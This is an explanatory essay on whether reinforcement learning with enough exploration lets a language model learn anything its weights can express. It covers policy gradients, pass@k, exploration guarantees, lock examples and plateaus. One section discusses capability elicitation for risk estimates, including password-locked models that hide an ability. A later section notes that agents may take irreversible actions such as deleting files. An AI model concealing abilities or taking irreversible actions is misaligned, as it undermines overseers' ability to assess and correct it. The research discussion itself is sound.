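# Can reinforcement learning solve every problem a model could solve, given enough exploration?

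## The claim and its premises

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. The method became well known through programs that reached superhuman play at Go and Atari video games. It is now a normal stage in building large language models, which first learn to predict text from a huge corpus (pretraining) and then receive further training with narrower aims. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace its large-scale use in language models to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. They credit DeepSeek-R1, a later model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with showing that reinforcement learning can substantially improve mathematical reasoning.

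These successes have encouraged a broader belief that reinforcement learning lets a language model keep improving until it has abilities that the pretrained model lacked, much as game-playing programs found new strategies by exploring. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this belief as common but argue against it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. David Silver and three co-authors had earlier made a bolder claim that, as restated in *Reward is Enough*, Wang's slides reviewing their paper, agents that learn by trial and error to maximise reward could learn behaviour that shows most if not all of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence.

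For language models, the belief is often that reinforcement learning would teach a model anything it could do if training explored enough to avoid local optima, which are points where no small change helps even though something better exists further away. This claim makes several assumptions, and the word "could" in it has at least three meanings.

### How the training works

Training starts from a prompt x, such as a maths question. The model writes a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a scoring rule assigns the response a reward r(x, y). For maths, the rule may compare the final answer with the known one, and for code it may run a set of tests. In the simplest case, a correct response earns 1 and any other earns 0. A reward that judges only the complete response is called an outcome reward, whereas a process reward scores each step or token. Outcome rewards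 are the usual choice. Wolfe points out in *REINFORCE* that they make it natural to treat the whole response as a single action, and the formulas below do so.

The policy is the rule by which the model chooses outputs. For a language model it is a probability distribution, π(y | x), over responses to a prompt, and the model's weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts, determine it. The pretrained model from which reinforcement learning starts is the base model. The aim is to raise the expected reward, the average reward of the responses that the policy samples:

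J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the training prompts and y from π(y | x)

With rewards of 0 and 1, J is simply the share of responses that are correct.

Policy-gradient methods change the weights in the direction that raises J, and they estimate that direction from sampled responses. The simplest of them is REINFORCE, whose update Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, write as

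θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ), where ∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make response y more probable, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. The algorithm samples some responses and makes each one more probable in proportion to its reward. The formula follows from the definition of J as the sum, over all possible responses, of probability times reward. The derivative of a probability equals that probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the gradient of J is an average over responses that the policy produces. A batch of samples is therefore enough to estimate the gradient, but a response absent from the batch contributes nothing to the estimate.

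A toy case shows how small the average step becomes when the model is rarely right. Suppose there are only two responses, one right and one wrong, and a single weight z sets the probability of the right one as p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Sampling the right response raises z by α(1 − p). Sampling the wrong one gives no reward and leaves z unchanged. The average step is therefore αp(1 − p), which is 0.25α when the model is right half the time and about 0.005α when it is right once in 200 attempts.

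In practice, trainers subtract a baseline from the reward, typically an average of the rewards seen so far. If two responses in a batch of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct response counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Most current work uses one of two descendants of REINFORCE, PPO or GRPO. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), clips the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive for very large changes in one update. GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the extra network that PPO trains to estimate the baseline and instead compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt.

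None of this helps when every sample fails. Huang and colleagues note that with rewards of 0 and 1, the estimated REINFORCE gradient is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the GRPO gradient is zero when the samples for a prompt are all incorrect or all correct, apart from an optional term that penalises drift from a reference model. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts will produce no correct response in about 96% of groups of eight samples.

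### Exploration and pass@k

Exploration means trying responses other than the policy's most likely ones. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) gives the reason for it: a policy cannot improve by sampling those same responses over and over. A language model already explores to some extent because it draws its tokens at random. Trainers can add more exploration by raising the temperature, which evens out the probabilities of the next token, or by rewarding entropy, a measure of how spread out those probabilities are. Yang and colleagues also count curricula, which order training problems by difficulty, and tree search as exploration tools.

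Training is exploration-limited when the bottleneck is the responses it samples, rather than what the weights can express or what the reward can detect. For example, *POPE* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on problems that it mostly could not solve. Long training produced non-zero reward on only about 6% of them. Standard methods for encouraging more varied tokens made similarly few problems solvable while entropy grew out of control, so adding randomness evidently does not guarantee enough exploration.

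The usual yardstick for what repeated sampling can find is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used the measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. On the paper's three example problems, a single sample had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 probability of success. By the formula, ten samples have about an 84% chance of including a correct solution to the second problem, but only about a 5% chance for the third. With 100 samples, the chance for the third rises to about 39%.

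Since nobody knows p exactly, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and calculated the chance that a random k of the 200 would include at least one that passed. If only one of the 200 passes, the estimated pass@100 is exactly 0.5, because half of all possible sets of 100 include that sample. Putting p = 1/200 into the formula above would give 0.39, and they show that this shortcut is biased.

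In maths, a response may also reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues took the 25 hardest questions that a base model had answered correctly in one set of school-level problems, checked its responses by hand, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Lucky guesses therefore explained little of the model's success on those questions, though they are a bigger concern as k, the number of attempts, grows.

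### Three meanings of "could solve"

A problem is *expressible* for a model if some setting of its weights solves it, whether or not anyone knows how to find that setting. The architecture and the number of weights stay fixed. A single question meets this standard easily, because the weights could just store its answer, so the standard is only interesting for a whole class of problems, including ones the model has not seen.

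A problem is *sampleable* if the model, with its present weights, produces a solution with non-negligible probability. It is *trainable* if a given training procedure, starting from those weights, reaches a policy that solves it within a stated budget of samples, computing power and time.

These meanings are easy to confuse. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) remark in *The Invisible Leash* that reinforcement learning seems unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Most readers will agree, but some may mean that no setting of GPT-2's weights reasons well, and others that a good setting exists but training would never find it.

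The strength of the popular claim also depends on what "could" means. If it means trainable, the claim is empty, because reinforcement learning can trivially teach whatever it can teach. If it means sampleable, the claim is the modest one that reinforcement learning can make occasional successes reliable. The claim is as sweeping as people seem to have in mind only if "could" means expressible. The weights then set the limit on what the model can solve, and the model needs only enough exploration to reach it.

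Of the three, only "sampleable" needs a numerical threshold. A language model turns its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. A poor candidate gets a small probability but never exactly zero, so any finite string of tokens also has a positive probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that this holds even for strings that the usual procedure for cutting text into tokens would never produce. On a literal reading of "sampleable", every language model can already solve every problem whose solution fits within its length limit.

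Uniform random sampling could in principle produce any answer, but the probability is too small to matter in practice. If 100 tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, the probability of one particular answer is (1/50,000)¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. A machine drawing a billion responses every second since the Big Bang would have drawn roughly 4 × 10²⁶. Even if a problem had 10¹⁰⁰ correct answers, the probability of drawing one of them would be only 10⁻³⁷⁰. Yue and colleagues concede in their discussion of pass@k that uniform sampling over tokens would produce the correct reasoning if k were astronomically large, but not within any feasible amount of time or computing.

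A pretrained model's distribution over tokens is far from uniform, and the chance of sampling a correct answer depends on how far. If the model gives each of the 100 tokens of a correct answer a probability of 0.9, that answer turns up about once in 38,000 samples, which is feasible. At 0.5 per token, it turns up about once in 1.3 × 10³⁰ samples, which is again too rare to find by sampling.

Wu and colleagues call a question accessible when the total probability of all correct responses, s, exceeds a chosen threshold ε. The sampling budget is a guide to choosing ε. With n samples, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which is about 63% when s equals 1/n and about 1% when s is a hundred times smaller. The chance of success also depends on the decoding settings, which are the rules for drawing tokens. Chen and colleagues found that for one of their models, a temperature of 0.2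 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for a hundred. Some settings also discard the least likely tokens, so a response that needs one of them has a probability of exactly zero, even though the softmax gave it a positive probability.

### The argument in five premises

With "could" read as expressible, the claim becomes an argument whose conclusion is that reinforcement learning will teach the model to solve the problem:

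1. Some setting of the model's weights solves the problem.
2. The reward ranks solutions highest, so that no policy earns more by doing something else.
3. Training keeps sampling solutions.
4. The updates turn those successes into a better policy, and do not stall on the way.
5. All this fits the budget of samples, computing power and time.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion is hard to dispute. The remaining questions are how often they do and how many of them exploration can make true.

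The first purpose of exploration is to secure premise 3. The word "keeps" matters in that premise because the policy being sampled changes during training. At the start, samples come from the base model, so finding solutions depends on its coverage, meaning how readily it samples optimal responses. After the first update, samples come from a different policy, which may produce solutions more or less often than the base model did. A single early success is not enough if later updates make the policy unlikely to produce similar responses.

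People also count on exploration for the part of premise 4 that concerns local optima, since a policy that has settled on a mediocre kind of response might escape by trying something else. Exploration doesn't secure the whole premise, because an update can be too small for reasons unrelated to which responses happen to be sampled. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can need exponentially many steps even with exact gradients, which one would get by averaging over infinitely many samples.

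More exploration does not secure premises 1 and 2. Trying more responses does not enlarge the set of policies that the weights can express, and it does not fix a reward that scores a wrong answer above a right one. It may even make the model more likely to find that wrong answer. Exploration also draws on the same budget as everything else, so enough exploration to satisfy premise 3 may by itself violate premise 5.

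### Why the claim matters

The claim affects how developers who use reinforcement learning to build abilities should spend their money. If training is limited by exploration, better ways of finding solutions should help. If premise 1 or 2 has failed, they will not help, and developers would need a different model or a different reward.

Developers also use such training to judge what a model could be made to do. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss for anyone to download, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The resulting model performed worse overall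 than OpenAI's o3, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

That finding shows what was trainable on a stated budget, which was enough for the release decision, provided that attackers train no better than OpenAI did. It is weaker evidence about what is expressible. For example, the model remained worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols even after training on data made for the purpose. The weights may be unable to support the skill, or this training run may have failed to produce it, in which case a better method might succeed.

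Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested the same kind of inference on models that showed a known ability only when the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the full ability without the password, but Roger warns that the approach may be unreliable where good demonstrations are lacking. A trainer then has to rely on what the model samples for itself, so the inference depends mainly on premise 3. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds the more mundane worries that training on demonstrations might need too many examples or, for some architectures, might not converge at all. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding problems are failures of premises 5 and 4 respectively, and they can occur even when the model regularly samples solutions.

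## What unlimited exploration guarantees and what it costs

The popular claim has the strongest support in environments small enough to list in a table. Reinforcement-learning theory usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and fixed probabilities for the reward and next state that follow each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. When a language model answers a question, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each action adds a token.

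### Trying everything infinitely often

Q-learning is a method that keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies them once for every step of delay. When the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it updates one entry:

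Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

The maximum runs over the actions b available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

Suppose that action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while action B gives no reward but leads to a second state whose only action gives 10. With γ = 0.9, B is worth 9. If a learner starts with a table of zeros, tries A first, and then always picks the action with the highest entry, it will never try B. Making it occasionally try B solves the problem. With α = 0.5, the first try of B raises the second state's entry to 5, and the second try raises B's own entry to 2.25, which is more than A's entry can ever reach.

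Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the algorithm's estimate of each action's value in each state converges to the true optimal value with probability 1. Their theorem assumes bounded rewards, a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and infinitely many tries of every action in every state. The learning rates for each entry must also add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as is true of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The infinite sum lets an entry move away from any bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes random fluctuations die out.

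In the proof, Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each step of experience on a card and stacking the cards in a deck. They define an artificial environment that replays cards from the deck and show that the current table holds exactly the optimal values for that environment. As the deck grows, the artificial rewards and transitions approach the real ones, so the table approaches the real optimal values.

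Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that requiring infinitely many tries of each action may seem a strong condition, but point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when outcomes are random. Even an action tried a thousand times might have had unlucky results every time. Q-learning's guarantee depends just as much on storing the values in a table, with a separate entry for each action in each situation. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly if the values are stored another way. A language model has no such separate entries, since training on one prompt changes the weights it uses for every other prompt. Infinite exploration alone therefore does not extend the guarantee to language models.

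The theorem also concerns only the table, and a learner could satisfy its conditions while acting at random forever. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) found conditions under which the learner's behaviour becomes optimal as well. They call an exploration rule "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" if it tries each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and in the limit picks the action with the highest entry.

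One such rule picks a random action with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c lies between 0 and 1, and otherwise picks the action with the highest entry. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so exploration never ends, but it becomes rare. With c = 0.5, the rule makes only about seven random choices in the first million visits to a state. If the probability fell as c/n² instead, the expected number of random choices over an endless run would be about 0.8, and the guarantee would fail. A positive probability of exploring at every step is not enough to ensure the guarantee. The softmax function gives every token a positive probability, but if training shrinks that probability fast enough, the model will try the token only finitely often.

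Singh and colleagues prove their result for SARSA(0), a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of the learner's own behaviour, including its exploratory actions. In a three-state example, they show that the best action in one state changes when half of the learner's actions are exploratory, because the learner sometimes takes a penalized action in a nearby state by chance. Exploration therefore has to fade for the learner to reach the policy that is best without exploration. The theorem again requires a table, and every state must be reachable from every other. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Singh and colleagues mention that purely greedy learners had produced impressive results, including the world's best backgammon program at the time.

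### Guarantees within a finite time

A guarantee about infinitely many tries puts no limit on how long training will take. Kearns and Singh (2002) observe in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that earlier results for general Markov decision processes all had this weakness. Their algorithm, E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), was the first with a bound on training time. It builds a model of the environment by recording what follows each action. It explores poorly understood states when it can reach them efficiently, and otherwise follows the best policy according to its model.

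Kearns and Singh prove that in an environment with N states, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average reward comes within ε of the best that any policy with mixing time at most T achieves. The mixing time is the number of steps a policy needs before its average reward gets close to its long-run level. The number of actions the learner takes and its computing time are polynomial in N, T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the largest reward. No algorithm could avoid the dependence on T. If the only reward lies behind a door that opens with probability 0.001 at each step, even a learner that knows the best policy has to wait about 1,000 steps on average.

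*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) obtains a similar guarantee by making the learner optimistic. The learner starts with a model in which every action in every state gives the maximum possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where every later reward is also the maximum. It follows the best plan under this model. Once it has tried an action in some state often enough, it replaces the imaginary outcome with the frequencies it has observed and plans again. Because the model predicts high rewards for unfamiliar actions, the learner explores without a separate instruction to do so. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that over T steps, the learner either gets nearly the optimal reward or has a good chance of learning something new. Since there is a limited amount to learn about the environment, exploration takes only a polynomial number of steps.

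A polynomial bound can still be very large. In their proof, an action counts as familiar after roughly (4NT·Rmax/ε)³ tries, where Rmax is the maximum reward. With N = 30 states, T = 30 and an allowed error ε of a tenth of Rmax, that is about 5 × 10¹³ tries of each action in each state. The formula allows for the worst kinds of randomness, but one try is enough if an action always has the same outcome in a given state.

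R-max must be given the maximum reward in advance, although Brafman and Tennenholtz believe this requirement could be dropped. More importantly, both algorithms require the current state to be identifiable, and they take longer to learn as the number of states grows. Kearns and Singh say they do not address environments so large that the learner must generalise from one state to another.

### A lock with 30 steps

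A combination lock is a simple example of how many attempts exploration can take. At each of 30 steps, the learner chooses between two actions, one of which is right. It receives a reward of 1 if all 30 choices are right and 0 otherwise, with no other feedback.

The lock has 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) combinations. A learner that guesses at random needs about a billion attempts on average, and has about a 0.1% chance of opening the lock within a million. Keeping a list of failed combinations only halves the average. Ten more steps would multiply the average by 1,024. REINFORCE starting from an even distribution does no better before its first success, because a batch in which every reward is zero leaves the policy unchanged.

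The lock becomes easy if the learner can see which of the 30 positions it has reached and a wrong action sends it back to the start. It can then try an action at each position and remember whether it worked. Each failure reveals the right action at one position, so the learner opens the lock after at most 30 failures, and after 15 on average. An optimistic learner like R-max explores this way, and it needs to try each action only once here because the lock has no randomness.

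Even when the learner can see its position, adding random actions to a greedy policy is a poor strategy. If the Q-table starts at zero, every entry stays at zero until the first reward, so the table gives no reason to prefer any action. A learner that breaks ties at random again has a one-in-a-billion chance on each attempt. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* uses this kind of lock to prove that mostly greedy exploration cannot find a good policy quickly in some environments, whereas E3 needs only polynomially many steps.

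The systematic learner succeeds because it can return to position 12 and recognise it. In text, however, every different sequence of tokens is a different state. Even with two possible tokens and 30 steps, the model faces about two billion states, counting all the partial responses. The number of states grows exponentially with length, so a learning time that is polynomial in the number of states is exponential in the length of the response. The guarantees for E3 and R-max are then little better than those for blind search. A language model does have access to the whole state, since nothing in the prompt or its own response is hidden, but to do better than blind search it must generalise across states, as neural networks often do.

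### Why a small set of policies is not enough

Because supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) generalises, it needs far fewer examples than there are possible inputs. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate predictors, since a good example can rule out a large share of them. Reinforcement learning might benefit in the same way if the weights can express only a limited set of policies, because training would then have to distinguish only between those.

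The lock shows why this fails in the worst case. There are 2³⁰ policies that fix all 30 actions in advance. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 30, so in principle 30 well-chosen yes-or-no answers would identify the right policy. But a failed attempt at the lock rules out only one policy and leaves the others equally likely. If we draw the choices as a binary tree, each policy leads to its own leaf, and only one leaf has a reward. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post, gives this tree as the standard example of a class that is small by the measure of supervised learning but hard to learn through trial and error. Premises 1 and 2 of the popular claim hold here, because the right policy is in the class and the reward identifies it perfectly. Training still exceeds any reasonable budget.

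Theorists use a quantity called coverability to describe when exploration is feasible. Let Π be the set of policies under consideration, let d(s) be the probability that a policy π from the set is in state s at step h, and let μ(s) be the probability that some reference distribution gives that state at the same step. Then

C = min over μ of [ max over π, h and s of d(s)/μ(s) ]

The best reference distribution gives each state at least 1/C times the probability that any policy in the set gives it. If C is small, one distribution can cover every state these policies might visit. In the tree, each leaf has a policy that reaches it with certainty. The best reference distribution gives each leaf a probability of 1/2³⁰, so C is 2³⁰. In the lock with visible positions, C cannot exceed the number of positions, because a uniform distribution over N positions gives each one a probability of 1/N.

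Low coverability means that a good reference distribution exists, but the learner may not know it or be able to sample from it. Still, *An Incomplete Theory for RL* reports that low coverability can keep the amount of exploration manageable for learners that estimate values, as Q-learning does. The proof requires a strong condition on the set of candidate value functions. Updating any candidate by one step of look-ahead must produce another function in the set, so enlarging the set can break the condition. It is not yet known whether a weaker condition would suffice.

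The known results are much worse for a learner that has only a set of policies, which the post sums up as "policy-based methods cannot explore". It cites a lower bound showing that no algorithm can guarantee success with a number of samples polynomial in the coverability, the logarithm of the number of policies, the number of actions, the episode length and the desired accuracy. Even with access to a simulator, such a learner cannot in general take advantage of low coverability.

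Lower bounds of this type use a lock with rich observations. Each position of the lock shows a new picture on every visit, and the learner has no list of possible rules for telling which pictures show the same position. The lock is small, so coverability is low, but the learner cannot tell when it has returned to a position. For a lock of H steps, about 2ᴴ policies are enough, whereas the set of possible value functions has around 2 to the power 2ᴴ members. If a learner is given that larger set, the bound on how much exploration it needs depends on the logarithm of the set's size, which is still exponential in H. The hard cases for policies are therefore compatible with the better guarantees for value functions.

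The remark about policy-based methods means that knowing which policies are possible is too little information to explore efficiently in every environment. REINFORCE can still try new things. Training a language model with policy gradients resembles this situation, since the weights define a set of policies but include no separate description of the environment. But a worst-case bound shows only that some hard environment exists, and maths problems may be easier.

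Language models also start from a base model that already samples sensible text, an advantage these bounds don't account for. Suppose no policy in the set makes any partial response more than C times as likely as the base model does. The base model is then a reference distribution with coverability at most C, and unlike the learner in the theorems, the trainer can sample from it. The advantage disappears for problems where the base model almost never succeeds. If the base model gives a particular answer once in a billion samples, a policy that reliably gives that answer is about a billion times as likely to produce it, so C would have to be about a billion.

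Theorists often avoid the problem by letting the learner start from states spread across the environment, rather than always at the beginning. Bhandari and Russo (2019) make this assumption in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* because policy gradients converge poorly without it. For some sets of policies, lower bounds persist even with these exploratory starts.

### Exploration can be harder than prediction

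A learner may have enough data to identify a good policy but still need an impractical amount of computation to find it. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, study this problem in environments with few underlying states, which the learner sees only through complicated observations. For example, a robot in a small maze might see only camera images. An unknown decoding function maps each observation to its underlying state, and the learner has a set of candidates for this function.

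Learners can explore such an environment in a number of episodes that is polynomial in the size of the underlying environment and the logarithm of the number of candidate decoding functions. Without further assumptions, however, the computing time grows with the number of candidates, which is exponential in network size when the candidates are neural networks. Deep learning is often good at prediction in practice, so the difficulty of learning a decoding function may not fully explain this computing time. Golowich and colleagues therefore ask whether exploration can be harder than prediction in the same environments.

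Their main result relies on an assumption from cryptography about noisy parities. There is a secret string of n bits. Each sample contains a random string of the same length and an extra bit that indicates whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd. Noise flips the extra bit with probability 1/2 − δ, so when δ is small, the bit is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. They assume that when δ is very small, the time needed to find the secret grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ. This implies that for suitable values of δ, finding the secret becomes strictly harder when the advantage over a coin toss shrinks from roughly δ to roughly δ².

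A simplified two-step environment shows how exploration causes this shrinkage. The state is a single hidden bit. Each observation contains a noisy parity sample with the hidden bit added to it, plus an encrypted copy of the bit. In the prediction problem, the learner also receives a label correlated with the hidden bit. Adding the label to the sample cancels the hidden bit and leaves an ordinary noisy parity problem. An exploring learner has no label, so it has to combine the two observations from the same episode. This also cancels the hidden bit, after adjusting for the action taken between them, but the noise from both observations accumulates.

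For example, if δ is 0.01, the parity bit in a single sample is right 51% of the time. Combining it with a label that is right 75% of the time gives a bit that is right 50.5% of the time, while combining two such parity bits gives one that is right only 50.02% of the time.

The full theorem needs longer episodes because random actions already cover a two-step environment fairly well. For any constant C, Golowich and colleagues construct a family of environments where exploration takes longer than prediction by a factor of at least (HAS·log|Φ|)^C. Here H is the episode length, A the number of actions, S the number of underlying states and |Φ| the number of candidate decoding functions. Exploration means finding, without rewards, a set of policies that together reach every underlying state about as often as possible. Prediction means estimating labels for observations like those a policy would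 encounter in one of these environments.

A second theorem covers learners that do pursue a reward. It assumes that strongly secure pseudorandom permutations exist. These are scrambling functions that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. In the environments that Golowich and colleagues construct, the learner cannot find a good policy efficiently even if it can use a ready-made prediction routine. Prediction is itself hard in these environments, so the theorem does not compare running times as the first one does. The routine doesn't help because every fixed sequence of actions leads to the underlying states with the same probabilities, so comparing two sequences gives the learner no informative labels to train on.

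These theorems don't establish how hard exploration is for current language models. Golowich and colleagues list cases in which exploration does reduce to prediction, including one-step episodes and environments where each action has a fixed outcome. A model that answers a question without outside tools fits both descriptions, because appending a token has a fixed outcome and the entire response can be treated as a single action. But the work these reductions require depends on the number of actions or underlying states. If every possible response counts as an action, there are too many for random choice to cover quickly. The cryptographic obstacle may therefore be absent for question answering, but finding a rare answer is still hard.

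### Mistakes that cannot be undone

So far, the learner has always been able to try again. Brafman and Tennenholtz show why this matters with an example in which only one action at the start leads to a good outcome, while any other leads to a state of very low value. Without prior knowledge, the learner can learn which action is right only by comparing several, and it can't do that if its first mistake is permanent. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore regard their results as interesting mainly for environments in which every state remains reachable. Kearns and Singh make a similar concession for discounted rewards. Their algorithm finds a policy that is nearly optimal from the state the learner is in at the end, which may not be a good one.

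Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop the assumption that the learner can always recover. Their agents could face any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Such an environment never restarts and may change over time. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the expected value of its future rewards approaches the best value achievable from its current position. An agent in an inescapable trap can meet this standard because it can achieve nothing better from there.

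Such agents exist in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one called Inq, which plans over a bounded horizon and is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. However, Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strongly asymptotically optimal agent, with probability 1, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent eventually either destroys itself or reaches a point where it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before its destruction became impossible.

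The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", where the agent can obtain nearly maximal rewards forever. Suppose an agent stops trying some course of action after a thousand attempts. Another possible environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give maximal rewards forever after attempt 1,001. An agent that must become optimal in every environment cannot ignore this possibility, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so the agent tries every computable course of action infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of those courses has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most about 0.004%, and it falls towards zero with further tries.

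The theorem concerns the distant future and agents guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment. No one trains language models to meet that standard, so the theorem does not imply that a particular training run will end in disaster. It does count against the idea that more exploration is always safer for performance, because in an environment with permanent mistakes, an agent that explores enough to rule out every missed opportunity will also find every accessible way to fail.

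An agent can avoid this by giving up on the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability. It chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain action that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. At the start, the agent believes there is a 25% chance that the uncertain action gives 1 from the first step and a 50% chance that it never will. Trying it once at the beginning raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed try at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.46, so the best decision is to stop exploring and take the safe 0.5, even though the agent will miss the higher reward if it becomes available later.

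Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. While learning, it can be no safer than the mentor's own choices, and it is not guaranteed to find the best policy overall.

Training on one-shot questions avoids permanent mistakes of this kind, because a model that gets a maths problem wrong can try exactly the same problem again. Kearns and Singh note that an earlier researcher made the learning problem easier by giving his agent a "reset" button, and question answering allows the same kind of reset. An agent that acts in the world often cannot reset. If it deletes the only copy of a file or sends a damaging message, starting a new episode does not undo it. Developers can train the agent in a simulation that they reset after each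 attempt, but it will learn about permanent consequences only if the simulation reproduces them.

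## Local optima and plateaus in policy-gradient learning

Policy-gradient methods keep no table of action values, so the guarantees for Q-learning do not cover them. Premise 4 requires that their small steps do not stall, but they can stall at local optima and elsewhere.

### Three ways to stall

Suppose a task has two steps. The policy takes the right action with probability p at the first step and q at the second, and it earns a reward of 1 only if both actions are right. Expected reward is then J = pq. Its gradient with respect to (p, q) is (q, p), so J rises with p at rate q and with q at rate p.

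If p and q are both 0.01, both components of the gradient are 0.01. Training moves slowly but in the right direction, so this is a plateau. If p and q are both exactly 0, the gradient is zero. Changing either probability alone doesn't change J, but raising both increases it, so this is a saddle point.

If the right action at the first step carries a penalty of 0.1, J becomes pq − 0.1p. Starting from p = q = 0, raising both probabilities to 0.05 lowers J to −0.0025, while raising both to 0.2 increases it to 0.02. Small changes cannot raise J, so p = q = 0 is a local optimum. A small random disturbance can move training away from a saddle point, but here the next updates lead back to the local optimum.

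Exploration can remove this local optimum if it gives the learner experience of the second step. Suppose half of all runs start at the second step. Then J = ½(pq − 0.1p) + ½q, and raising q increases J whatever p is. Once q exceeds 0.1, raising p also increases J. Drawing more samples from the same policy does not remove the plateau, because it improves the estimate of a small gradient without making the gradient larger.

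### The softmax gradient for one prompt

For a single prompt with finitely many possible responses, we can work out exactly where training might stall. Give each response a its own adjustable score θₐ, called a logit, and let the softmax function turn the logits into probabilities:

πₐ = exp(θₐ) / Σ exp(θ_b), and J = Σ π_b r_b

Both sums run over all responses b. A small increase in θₐ raises πₐ at the rate πₐ(1 − πₐ) and lowers every other probability π_b at the rate πₐπ_b. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

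∂J/∂θₐ = πₐ rₐ − πₐ Σ π_b r_b = πₐ (rₐ − J)

For a single prompt with a separate logit for each response, the policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the current average reward. With finite logits every probability is positive, so the gradient is zero only if all the rewards are equal. There are therefore no bad local optima or saddle points in this case.

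Policy-gradient learning can have very long plateaus, because the update for each response is scaled by its probability πₐ, which makes the update for a rare response tiny. Suppose two responses have rewards that differ by Δ, and the better one has a small probability ε. Each exact gradient step raises that probability by about 2αΔε², where α is the learning rate, so the better response needs about 1/(2αΔε) steps to become common. With α = 1, Δ = 0.5 and ε = one in a million, that is a million steps, even if each step averages over infinitely many samples.

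With three responses, training can even make the best one less likely for a while. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.1 and the probabilities are 0.01, 0.9 and 0.09, so J is 0.469. The formula changes the three logits by +0.0053, +0.0279 and −0.0332. One step with α = 1 raises J to 0.471, but the probability of the best response falls from 1% to 0.98% because the logit of the mediocre response rises faster. Shifting probability from the bad response to the mediocre one is the quickest way to raise the average reward here.

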